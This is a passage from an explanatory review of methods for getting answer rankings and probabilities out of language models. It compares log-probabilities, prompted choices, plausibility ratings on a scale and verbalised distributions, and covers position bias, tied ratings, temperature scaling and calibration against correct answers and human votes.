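Kauf and colleagues conclude that log-probability is the more reliable measure. It was more consistent across models but not always more accurate. The best score in the table comes from a prompt, and instruction tuning raised that score while lowering the log-probability score. The prompt presented both sentences, and the score came from comparing the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the answer, much like letter-based scoring. The rating prompt, which is closer to scored plausibility, did worse on the same model. Chen and colleagues' judge models are of similar size, so a poor result from one of them could also come from the prompt.

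A second experiment shows a weakness of using the probability of a whole sentence. "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" makes sense if the girl has dressed up as a canary, but not if the previous sentence only says that Anna was a cute child. The probability of "beak" was higher after the canary costume in 90% to 99% of such items, depending on the model, but the probability of the whole sentence was higher in only 76% to 84%. Once "beak" has appeared, a yellow tail is no longer surprising in either context, and the later words can cancel the difference. Long answer options could have the same problem if only one or two words decide whether they fit.

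### Five methods on one task

Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, compared more methods on questions about how people use language, including irony, metaphor and humour. Each question had two, four or five options, one of which was the intended interpretation. They tried five ways of finding a model's choice:

- letting it answer freely and classifying the reply by hand
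- scoring the words of each option, with and without corrections
- scoring the options' labels
- having it rate each option on a five-point scale
- comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to see which option was most similar to the question

The best method depended on the model and the type of question. Scoring labels worked best for three of the four models. For GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, free answers were slightly better, and scoring the options' words also beat scoring labels. For an older GPT model, the best method varied between free answers, words and labels depending on the type of question.

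Ratings did poorly, even though Tsvilodub and colleagues tried four wordings of the scale and reported only the best one for each model. They recommend against ratings because the extra computation brought no clear benefit. They based this advice on models from 2023 or earlier and on questions with one intended answer. They also tested how well each method predicted people's choices, but compared only how often people and models chose the intended answer for each type of question. A model could match people on this measure while missing the intended answer on different questions and ordering the other options quite differently.

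### Larger and newer models

Log-probabilities can reveal abilities that prompts miss, even in a larger model. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) re-examined a comprehension test on which models had done poorly when asked to answer in words. Llama 2 70B gave the right response a higher log-probability on every item.

As models improve, though, prompting works better. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction and found that prompting and comparing probabilities were both accurate. They also tested whether a model's prompted answers reveal its own probabilities. If so, the answers should predict those probabilities better than a nearly identical model would. They found no evidence of this, so prompting is not just a noisier way to measure the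 same probabilities.

Sentence probability and prompted judgement can produce quite different rankings, even in large models. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (Orth, Mondorf and Plank, 2025) had four models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, estimate how probable 144 conditional statements were, such as "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working". These estimates correlated only weakly with the sentence probabilities, with a Spearman's rho of 0.19 to 0.33. They correlated slightly more strongly with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of minus the average log-probability per token. Those correlations ranged from −0.27 to −0.38, and are negative because perplexity falls as the average log-probability rises. This comparison doesn't show which ranking is closer to people's.

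Pasternak's *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (October 2026) tested whether 17 instruction-tuned models recognise the right emphasis in an answer. The models came from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families and had 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural, while "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Sentence probability did better than chance on every model and clearly better than prompting on the small ones.

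Some larger models did better when the prompt showed both sentences and asked for the letter of the better one than when they were scored by sentence probability. Gemma 4 31B reached 95.3% with this prompt, the highest score of all and well above its sentence-probability score. Asking for a yes or no about one sentence at a time generally worked less well.

Pasternak suggests that capital letters and other markers of emphasis are unlikely in a model's normal output, which distorts the sentence probabilities. A model can judge a sentence even if it would be unlikely to write it. To test this, Pasternak marked the emphasis with random symbols instead. Accuracy fell for both methods, but more for sentence probability. The choice prompt was significantly better in 12 of the 34 combinations of model and prompt, up from 5. The test concerned emphasis rather than plausibility, but the finding could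 also apply to answer options with unusual wording.

### The places below the top answer

These accuracy figures are all for comparing pairs or choosing a single best answer, whereas *PRobELM* uses perplexity to rank eleven scenarios. One is a fact that was added to the database Wikidata after the model's training data ended, such as a Brazilian footballer's new Spanish citizenship. The other ten are less plausible alternatives, selected by how often similar facts occur together in Wikidata. The best of ten models, Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, ranked the real fact first in 44% to 53% of cases, compared with 9% by chance.

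The format made a large difference for some models. OLMo 1B was right 42% of the time when the scenarios were answers to a question, but only 22% when they filled a blank. Across models and formats, the benchmark's score for the whole order correlated at 0.998 with a score based only on the real fact's position, and therefore adds almost nothing about the other ten places. The reference order also comes from a database, so a high score would not show agreement with people.

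The gap-filling study mentioned at the start, *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, does use human answers. At least 100 people completed each of 3,085 sentences with one word. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people's most common answer was "hive", followed by "swarm" and "bee". Pythia 2.8B's most probable first tokens were "swarm", "bee" and then "h", which may be the start of "hive". The study scored only the first token of each word, which avoided the length problem but meant it couldn't distinguish words that begin with the same token.

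The correlation of 0.48 between model and human ranks comes from this model, the best of those tested. Larger models generally matched people better, but none of the models tested had more than 2.8 billion parameters or any instruction tuning. An earlier study, *Large-scale cloze evaluation* by Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024), found that a much smaller Pythia model put people's most common answer first only 28% of the time. The model ranked common answers too low and rare ones too high.

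Part of that pattern is unavoidable because the most common answer is already in first place, so any disagreement can only move it down, and the rarest answer can only move up. A model with random errors and no particular bias would show the same pattern. The probabilities are more informative. Words that three quarters of people gave had an average probability of only about 0.25 in Pythia 2.8B, and some of the remaining probability went to words that nobody had given. The noise ceiling for the rank correlation is below 1 because many of the rarest answers came from a single person in a hundred, so their order is mostly chance.

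## Scored plausibility: rating each option separately

The probability a model assigns to an answer depends on the answer's wording as well as its plausibility. In scored plausibility, the model instead rates the plausibility of each option directly, one at a time. The method's main weakness is that a model often gives several options the same rating, which leaves their order undecided.

### The rating prompt

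Chen and colleagues have the model rate each option in a separate prompt with a whole number from 1 to 5, then sort the options by rating. The prompt defines 1 as impossible, 2 as technically possible, 3 as plausible, 4 as likely and 5 as very likely. One run takes 375 calls for the 125 Social IQa questions and 625 for the 125 CommonsenseQA questions. The calls are independent, so they can all run at the same time.

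The scale suits events better than labels. For natural language inference, the model rates how plausible a label such as "neutral" is as a description of the relationship between two sentences. But "neutral" already means that the statement may or may not be true, so it is unclear what it would mean to rate that label "technically possible". This may be one reason scoring does worse than the other two methods on inference labels.

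### What separate ratings avoid

A prompt with one option has no option letters and no list to reorder, so the biases of direct ranking and first-token logits can't arise in the same form. The model can also rate every option highly, as people did for Ash's question, or give every option a 1, so its ratings show whether the top-ranked option is a good answer.

The human raters had the same task, but the human score for each option is the average of five ratings, which can take 21 values between 1 and 5. A single rating from a model can take only five values, so ties are much more common in the model's ranking.

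A model's ratings can differ considerably from people's on the shared scale and still order the options reasonably well. On Social IQa, Mistral's ratings had more than twice the total squared error that would result from giving every option the average human rating. Yet the rankings from Mistral's ratings agreed with people's about as well as those from Llama's ratings, which were considerably closer to the human values.

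### The order of the scale

Rating each option separately removes the list of options, but the model still chooses from a list of scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out that this is also a multiple-choice question, so the model may prefer scores in certain positions. They had six open models rate stories, summaries and chatbot replies on a five-point scale with a description of each score. They listed the scores in ten different orders, so that each score appeared twice in every position. A model with no position bias would then choose each position 20% of the time.

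On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose almost evenly. Telling the models to ignore the order had practically no effect. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

This bias probably harms a ranking less than a preference for certain option letters does. Every option is rated on the same scale, presented in the same order, so a judge that favours the last entry will tend to rate all the options too high. Their order can stay the same, but more of them will get a 5, which creates ties.

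Xu and colleagues also checked how much the order of the scale affects rankings. For each prompt, they ranked four texts by average score, once over the ten orders and once over ten runs in the usual order. The top text differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had little position bias, it differed on 21% to 38%. Ties may account for part of this. The models ran at temperature 0, always choosing the most probable token, so ten runs in the usual order mostly repeat the same whole number. Several texts can then share first place, which is less likely with averages over different orders.

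### Why ratings tie

On a five-point scale, five options can all get different ratings only if the model uses every value once, which means rating one option impossible and another very likely. If a model picked ratings at random, at least two options would tie in 52% of three-option questions and 96% of five-option questions. If it picked only from 3, 4 and 5, the figures would be 78% and 100%. Real ratings are not random, and a model can easily separate a good answer from an absurd one. But ties are most likely between options that are close in plausibility, where a ranking would be most informative.

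A tie is sometimes reasonable. The human ratings don't establish a real difference between "relieved" and "accomplished", so a model could reasonably rate both 4. But a model could also give two options a 4 when people see a clear difference between them.

Models make the problem worse by using only a few of the values available. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), Qwen3-32B labelled 872 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and rated its confidence in each label from 0 to 100. It used only eight values (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98) and chose 95 more than half the time.

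These numbers are confidences, not plausibility ratings. A model normally picks the label it considers most likely, so its confidence should usually be high. Plausibility ratings should spread more widely because they also cover poor answers. Still, confidences clustered on a few values in more than one model and dataset. Across four datasets, the five most common values made up an average of 92% of Qwen's confidences and 96% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the models reasoned first, these shares fell only to 89% and 90%.

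### Expected scores

When a model prints "4", it has also computed probabilities for the other ratings. The expected score uses all of them:

expected score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

Here p(1) to p(5) are the probabilities of the five digits as the next token, scaled to add up to 1. The result is the average rating the model would give over a very large number of answers to the same prompt. The next table uses invented probabilities for Ash's question.

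| Option | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Printed rating | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| relieved | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.3 |
| accomplished | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.8 |
| proud | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 | 4.8 |

"Relieved" and "accomplished" both get a 4, but the model's probabilities leaned towards a 5 for "relieved" and a 3 for "accomplished". Sorting by expected score breaks the tie and reproduces the human order of "proud", "relieved", "accomplished".

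Expected scores can break ties, but they can also reverse the order of the printed scores. Suppose a model gives one option a 5 with probability 0.45, a 4 with probability 0.15 and a 3 with probability 0.40. It prints "5", but the expected score is 4.05. It gives another option a 4 with probability 0.90 and a 5 with probability 0.10, so it prints "4", but the expected score is 4.10 and the second option ranks higher. A researcher who wants to keep the printed order can use expected scores only to break ties.

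The calculation also treats the steps of the scale as equally large, so the step from "impossible" to "technically possible" counts as much as the step from "likely" to "very likely". This assumption is debatable, but averaging the human ratings requires it too, so the two calculations are at least consistent.

Computing expected scores requires access to token probabilities, and the same checks apply as for first-token logits. With a reasoning model, the reasoning may already have determined the rating before the model writes it. The digit probabilities then reflect that one chain of reasoning, not the range of ratings the model might have given after other chains.

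### How much the expected score helps

Merdjanovska and colleagues tested this idea on their confidences from 0 to 100, which usually have two digits. They calculated an expected value for each digit and combined them:

expected confidence = 10 × (expected first digit) + (expected second digit)

This is an approximation, because the model's interface gives probabilities for the second digit only after the first digit the model wrote. If the model wrote 95 but might have written 80, the second-digit probabilities apply only to numbers in the nineties. The first digit matters much more, so the error is usually small. The formula also cannot represent 100, because it would count the first digit as 10. A scale from 1 to 5 avoids both problems because each rating is a single digit.

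In each of the four datasets, Qwen3-32B printed at most 12 different confidences, while there were at least 630 distinct expected values. On the film reviews, the number of distinct values rose from 8 to 630.

To test whether the finer values were useful, the study measured AUARC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. To draw the curve, the researcher discards the model's least confident answers first and plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share discarded. The area is large if the discarded answers are mostly wrong. Printed confidences scored 0.713 and expected confidences 0.736, compared with 0.652 for random confidences.

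The size of this gain depends on how the measure treats ties. If half the answers have a confidence of 95, no cut-off can discard only some of them. Merdjanovska and colleagues therefore draw the curve in steps, which gives no credit for cut-offs that don't exist. If they connected the points with straight lines, the printed confidences would score 0.758 and look better than the expected ones. Their argument for steps is sound if the aim is to choose a cut-off. But AUC, which normally counts a tie as half right, rose only from 0.661 to 0.670.

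The expected values therefore offered many more possible thresholds, but they ranked right answers above wrong ones only slightly more often than the printed values did, counting ties as half. This suggests that an expected score breaks ties between answer options somewhat better than chance. The study compared confidences with correct labels, so it can't show whether the broken ties would match human plausibility ratings.

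### Finer scales and repeated sampling

Models don't necessarily use the extra values when given a finer scale. Merdjanovska and colleagues repeated their test with a scale from 0 to 9, and the printed confidences did about as well as on the scale from 0 to 100. The table gives averages over four datasets for Qwen3-32B.

| Method | AUARC | Share of the five most common values |
|---|---|---|
| One printed number, 0 to 9 | 0.716 | 99% |
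| One printed number, 0 to 100 | 0.713 | 92% |
| Average of four numbers, 0 to 9 | 0.728 | 66% |
| Average of four numbers, 0 to 100 | 0.734 | 45% |
| Expected value, 0 to 100 | 0.736 | 1% |

A longer list of described scores can also increase position bias. Xu and colleagues compared scales with two, three, five and nine points, measuring bias from 0 to 1. Five of the six judges were least biased with three or five points. For Gemma-3-27B, bias rose from 0.114 with five points to 0.220 with nine. Part of that increase comes from the datasets used, since only two of the four had a nine-point version. On those two datasets alone, the five-point figure works out at about 0.15. The bias still increased with nine points for five of the six judges.

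Averaging several ratings of the same option works better than using a finer scale. With enough samples, the average approaches the expected score, so averaging gives a similar result without access to token probabilities. In the example above, single random ratings of "relieved" and "accomplished" would tie 41% of the time and come out in the wrong order 10% of the time. Averaging four ratings of each option lowers these chances to 12% and 6%, respectively.

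In the confidence test, though, four samples used 6.8 times as many tokens as asking for a label alone, while the expected value used 1.7 times as many. Token probabilities were not available for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so only sampling could be used of the two methods. Sampling raised its AUARC from 0.771 to 0.790.

Repeated sampling helps only if the answers vary. At temperature 0 they hardly vary, so changing the order of the scale between runs is more useful. Xu and colleagues found that averaging over ten different orders improved agreement with human ratings. Five different orders gave 87% of that improvement and three gave 70%, while ten runs in the same order gave 8%. Most of the improvement came from judges with a strong position bias.

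Raising the temperature also varies the answers, but it improved the correlation with human ratings of stories for only one of Xu and colleagues' six judges and left the others about the same. Qwen3.5-9B's correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.31, which they attribute to the finer gradations that averaging recovers.

Some newer models give almost the same number every time, even at temperatures above 0. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to rate how likely certain events were on a scale from 0 to 100, it typically gave the same number in all 30 samples. Averaging identical ratings can't break a tie between two options.

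### Models avoid the middle of the scale

*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) compared likelihood ratings from people and models. It took 105 questions from COPA, a test about causes and effects, and made each question's two possible answers into separate items. One question describes a drought and offers two possible effects, that the crops perished or that the water became contaminated. In the original test, the test-taker picks the more likely effect, but here people and models rated each effect by itself, much as in scored plausibility.

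Between 25 and 30 people rated each of the 210 items on a slider from 0 to 100. A guide beside the slider labelled ranges of numbers, such as 16 to 34 for "unlikely" and 66 to 84 for "likely". Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek R1, got the same guide and rated every item 30 times.

People used the whole scale, while the models rarely gave ratings near the middle. Even GPT-5, which avoided the middle least, seldom chose values close to 50. The models' typical ratings were similar to people's for events that people considered very likely or very unlikely, but often differed for events in between.

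The models' ratings also varied much less between samples than human ratings varied between people. For Gemini 3, this was true of every item. Higher temperatures produced more variety, but some models began to write endless random text before their ratings varied as much as people's did. Giving the model a different persona for each sample, such as a barista in Ottawa or a factory worker in Detroit, had little effect. More reasoning did not significantly change the typical rating of any of the 30 items on which Kamath and colleagues tested it.

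Unreliable human data can't explain the gap. When 30 new people rated a random sample of 30 items, their average ratings correlated with the original ones at a Spearman's rho of 0.98. Ratings of the answer options from Palta and colleagues could not reach that reliability, because each average rests on five ratings. The items here are also easier to put in order than three good answers to one question, because they range from nearly impossible to nearly certain.

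Kamath and colleagues found no item that people closely agreed was moderately likely. When the average rating was near 50, individual ratings were spread widely around it. A model that gives nearly the same rating every time can't reproduce this spread, even if its average matches the human average.

### Agreement on the order of plausibility

Models do better when the task is to sort events into a few broad grades. *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) uses sets of four sentences that differ only in who performs an action. In one set, the person on a soccer field who catches the ball with their hands is a goalie, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina. These are meant to be, in that order, clearly plausible, somewhat plausible, somewhat implausible and clearly implausible.

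Eight psycholinguistics students each graded 120 sentences from 30 such sets. Baghel and colleagues compared their grades with GPT-5.1's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. The model agreed with individual students about as well as the students agreed with each other, with average kappas of 0.530 and 0.529. A weighted version, which treats neighbouring grades as partial agreement, gave 0.821 for the model and 0.806 for the students.

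This is compatible with the divergence that Kamath and colleagues found, because the two studies set different standards. Suppose people give four events average ratings of 5, 35, 65 and 95, and a model gives them 2, 10, 90 and 98. The model's order matches theirs, but its ratings of the two middle events are each 25 points off. *STRIVE* would give the model credit for the order, while the comparison of likelihood ratings would show the error. Agreeing with the students as well as they agree with each other is also a lower standard than matching the average of nearly 30 people.

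GPT-5.1 also had advantages that a judge model in scored plausibility lacks. Its prompt contained all four sentences together, and most sets were designed to cover the full range from normal to absurd. The prompt also included the intended grade of each sentence, with an instruction to check it. The students' average ratings followed the intended order, so a model that accepted most of the intended grades would have agreed with the students fairly well. These results are therefore better evidence about comparing options than about rating them separately.

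Both studies found the middle of the scale hardest to judge. The best model in *STRIVE* correctly judged only 57% of the somewhat implausible sentences, which were also the ones the students disagreed about most. Second-best answer options tend to fall in the same part of the scale, with average human ratings close to the midpoint of 3. If a judge model pushes these options towards the ends of the scale, it can still identify the best answer, but the second-best may tie with it or score as low as the worst.

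## What the numbers behind a ranking mean: correctness and human disagreement

A model can rank the options correctly and still assign them misleading numbers. The numbers matter when a researcher needs more than the order, for example to tell whether the second-best answer is nearly as good as the best or one that hardly anyone would choose. A probability can describe either how often the model is right or how many people would agree with an answer, and the two can differ widely on the same question.

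### Two meanings of 0.7

Suppose a model gives "proud" a probability of 0.7. This could mean that, across many questions, 70% of the answers to which the model gives 0.7 are right, which is how *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) defines good calibration. It could also mean that 70% of people would choose "proud" for this question.

The hundred people and two models in this table are invented. The people answer Ash's question and split as shown in the first row, and the majority's choice counts as correct.

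| | Proud | Relieved | Accomplished |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Cautious model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Confident model | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

Both models give the same ranking, but the cautious model's probabilities also match people's answers exactly. If they do so on every question, its top answer is always the majority's choice and therefore always correct, so 0.7 is much too low as a probability of being correct. If the confident model is right on 98% of such questions, it is well calibrated for correctness, but it gives almost no probability to "relieved", which one person in five chooses.

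Answer keys usually come from a majority or an expert, so on questions that divide people, a single set of numbers can't give both the probability that each answer is correct and the share of people who would choose it. The two would match if the key contained one randomly chosen person's answer to each question, because "proud" would then be correct on 70% of questions with this split.

The usual measure of calibration for correctness is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the model's answers into bins by the probability of the chosen option and computes

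ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average probability in the bin|

In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), 93% of the medical exam answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96 were right, a gap of 3 percentage points. For GPT-3.5, 55% of the answers with a similar probability were right, a gap of about 41 points. The Brier score, another common measure, is the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

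Expected calibration error (ECE) uses only the probability of the chosen answer, so it doesn't assess the lower places in a ranking. A model can also have an ECE of 0 without ranking the answers at all. This happens, for example, when each of three labels is correct on a third of the items and the model always gives every label a probability of one third.

### What each method returns

Only some of the methods return probabilities. The next table gives invented examples for Ash's question and adds a fourth method, the verbalised distribution, in which the model writes out a probability for every option.

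| Method | Relieved, accomplished, proud | Do the numbers add up to 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ranking | 2nd, 3rd, 1st | there are only places |
| First-token logits, after softmax | 0.24, 0.09, 0.67 | always |
| Scored plausibility | 4, 4, 5 | no, each rating is separate |
| Verbalised distribution | 30%, 15%, 55% | only if the model gets the sum right |

A written order contains no probabilities, so it can't be well or badly calibrated. A rating of 4 means "likely" on the scale in the prompt, but it doesn't correspond to any particular frequency. A researcher could assign it one by counting how often options rated 4 are the official answer, though the result would be coarse because there are so few distinct ratings. The 4 can be compared with people's average ratings without conversion.

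Softmax always produces what looks like a distribution of opinion, but we can only tell from data whether it matches the model's accuracy or people's choices.

### Changing the numbers without changing the order

The most common correction for badly calibrated probabilities is temperature scaling. It divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

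A temperature above 1 makes the distribution flatter and one below 1 makes it sharper. Here is the effect on logits of 20 for "relieved", 18 for "accomplished" and 15 for "proud":

| Temperature | Relieved | Accomplished | Proud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

Dividing the logits by a positive temperature does not change their order, so the ranking is the same in every row. Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho are therefore the same at any temperature, while ECE and the distances from human votes can change a great deal. This means a model can rank the options very well and still be badly calibrated, and that changing the temperature cannot correct a wrong ranking.

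However, scaling can reverse the order of two options when a researcher averages probabilities over runs that present the options in different orders, because scaling before averaging changes how much each run counts. Averaging the log-probabilities instead avoids this.

Researchers choose the temperature using questions with known answers, which should resemble the questions they will apply it to. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) chose a temperature of 3.3 for Google's Gemma 3 12B on two-option questions because it gave the lowest ECE. A researcher who wants to match human votes would instead minimise the distance between the model's probabilities and the vote shares, and would usually get a different temperature. It is likely to be higher on questions that divide people.

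### Mistral and Qwen on inference labels

The sentence pairs from VariErr NLI are a real example where the best model depends on whether we compare the order or the numbers. Chen and colleagues compared the first-token distributions of their three judge models with the combined human votes, without giving the models any explanations. Lower values are better for all three distances.

| Judge model | KL divergence | Jensen-Shannon distance | Total variation distance |
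|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.261 | 0.295 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.00 | 0.264 | 0.278 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.24 | 0.296 | 0.321 |

Mistral has a much lower KL divergence than Qwen, but its first-token ranking agrees less well with people's (tau of 0.41, against 0.46 for Qwen). An invented sentence pair shows how this can happen. The label columns give shares or probabilities.

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | KL divergence | Tau |
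|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | | |
| Flat model | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Sharp model | 0.98 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 1 |

The sharp model has the right order, but KL divergence heavily penalises it for giving almost no probability to labels that 40% of people chose. The flat model reverses the top two labels, but this adds little to its divergence. Dividing the sharp model's logits by 4 would give probabilities of 0.64, 0.24 and 0.12 and reduce its divergence to 0.01.

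Mistral and Qwen are practically level on Jensen-Shannon distance, and Qwen is closer to the human distribution on total variation distance. Mistral's advantage is therefore mostly that it less often gives almost no probability to a label that some annotators chose, which is not enough to call it better calibrated to people.

The KL figures are also poor in absolute terms. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence between any set of votes and an even split over three labels is at most 1.10 (the logarithm of 3). Llama's average of 1.24 is higher, so giving every label one third would have scored better. Qwen's average of 1.00 would beat an even split only if people were almost unanimous on nearly every pair, which is unlikely because these pairs come from a collection chosen for disagreement.

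### Probability as the chance of being right

Early evidence on correctness favoured base models. As Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) summarise it in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, training on raw text produces well-calibrated probabilities, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer, makes the calibration significantly worse.

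Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, mainly studied base models but also tested one trained with RLHF. Its probabilities looked very badly calibrated, which the researchers found unsurprising because RLHF pushes a model's predictions towards whatever earns the most reward. A single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tests, which suggests that RLHF had mainly made the distributions too sharp. The researchers warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that no temperature can remove.

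*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) later narrowed down the cause by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version trained further on example replies, and a version that also had direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The study's explanation is that ordinary next-token training uses a proper loss, which is lowest when the model gives the true probabilities, while DPO's loss lacks this property. The study also counted different wordings of the same answer together, so competition between wordings can't explain the result.

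If preference training leaves the token probabilities poorly calibrated, the model might still be able to state its confidence in words. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested this on ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude with three sets of factual questions. The stated confidences were typically better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, often with about half the ECE.

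Overconfidence persisted in later models. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o mini had a raw confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. After a fitted correction, GPT-4o's ECE was at most 4.8% on every test. The average ECE across all the models was highest on a set of medical questions, at 7.4%. Xie and colleagues predicted a separate temperature for each token instead of using a single one, and report calibration 10% to 50% better than with earlier corrections. All the answer letters in a question still get the same temperature, so this method doesn't change the order of the options either.

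In 2026, researchers were still proposing corrections for models after preference training, such as *DiCal* (2026), and had found that stated confidence helps only under some conditions. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua, 2026) tested models that predict whether a shopper will do something, such as use a coupon. It compared the probability of "YES" as the first token with a number from 0 to 100 that the model stated before giving any verdict. The stated numbers had a Brier score of 0.15, while the token probabilities scored 0.47, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. However, both measures ranked the shoppers about equally well.

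The stated numbers helped only when outcomes were about as common as in the training data, and they did worse than token probabilities in models whose token probabilities were already well calibrated. A researcher therefore has to check either source against known answers before treating its numbers as the probability of being correct. The study also ranked shoppers rather than options within a question, so it provides little evidence about the options ranked second and third.

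### Probability as a share of people

Token probabilities are also typically too sharp when used to estimate human disagreement. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, first tested this with a coin. They gave the model the probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip. Its next-token probabilities for "H" and "T" were far from those given in the prompt, even though it only had to reproduce them. The results were much closer when the model wrote a sequence of 30 flips or stated the distribution.

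They then asked five models to predict how groups of people had answered survey questions. The questions came from OpinionQA (100 contentious questions, with groups such as Democrats and women), international surveys (100 questions), and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read certain books. Every prompt told the model to answer as a member of the group, and some also included the group's real answers to the five most similar questions. The table shows the average total variation distance between the predicted and real answers for three of the models.

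| Source of the distribution | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised distribution | 0.229 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| Sequence of 30 letters | 0.278 | 0.318 | 0.328 |
| Log-probabilities, temperature-scaled | 0.273 | 0.296 | 0.469 |
| Log-probabilities, unscaled | 0.550 | 0.455 | 0.495 |

An even split over the options scored 0.363, better than any model's unscaled log-probabilities. Verbalised distributions were the closest to the human distributions for all three models. The sequences are at a disadvantage because even 30 random draws from the true distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average.

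Temperature scaling halved GPT-4's distance, from 0.550 to 0.273, without changing the order of the options. Most of its error therefore came from overly sharp probabilities, and a rank measure would have scored both versions the same. The verbalised distribution was still 0.044 closer than the scaled one, but this is a much smaller advantage than it had over the unscaled one. A researcher who needs only a ranking has less reason to abandon log-probabilities than one who needs shares.

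Temperature scaling barely helped Llama, whose score afterwards was 0.469. A very high temperature turns any distribution into an even split, which would have scored better, at 0.363, so the temperature used can't have been the best one for these questions.

Meister and colleagues also asked people to guess the groups' answers to the two surveys of Americans. GPT-4's verbalised distributions did better than the human guessers, scoring 0.204 against 0.250. Meister and colleagues don't consider this a great achievement, since people are known to be poor at guessing the opinions of groups they don't belong to. Models also produced stereotypes. When told only to answer as Democrats, they gave "very unlikely to read" an average share of 13% on the book questions, compared with 33% among actual Democrats.

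*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) used verbalised distributions because of these results, testing models on 144 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-5 averaged 0.86, the highest of the models tested. Agreement varied between countries, with DeepSeek R1 scoring 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt. Liu and colleagues did not try log-probabilities, so their study can't confirm that verbalised distributions are the better choice.

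Two studies from 2026 used verbalised distributions to label text. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each label. For every model, the full distribution was closer to people's votes than the top label alone, both on opinion in news sentences and on hate speech. For Claude Sonnet 5 on the news sentences, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from people's votes was 0.130 for the full distribution and 0.259 for the top label alone. This comparison is a weak test of how the models rank the labels below the top one, because taking some probability from the top label and spreading it evenly over the others would also bring the prediction closer to divided votes.

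Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, show that training for the correct label can move a model further from people. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that verbalises its distributions and tested it on ChaosNLI:

| Training | Accuracy | Jensen-Shannon distance from votes |
|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 60.3% | 0.375 |
| Rewarded for the majority label | 69.9% | 0.477 |
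| Rewarded for matching the vote shares | 76.8% | 0.181 |

Rewarding the majority label improved accuracy but made the model's distributions less like people's. Rewarding the full distribution improved both accuracy and similarity to people, so a model doesn't have to give up accuracy to represent disagreement. Before training, the small model's stated shares (first row) were probably no closer to people's votes than an even split, which Nie and colleagues measured at a distance of 0.30 from the votes on the MNLI part of ChaosNLI.

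### Exam takers and travellers

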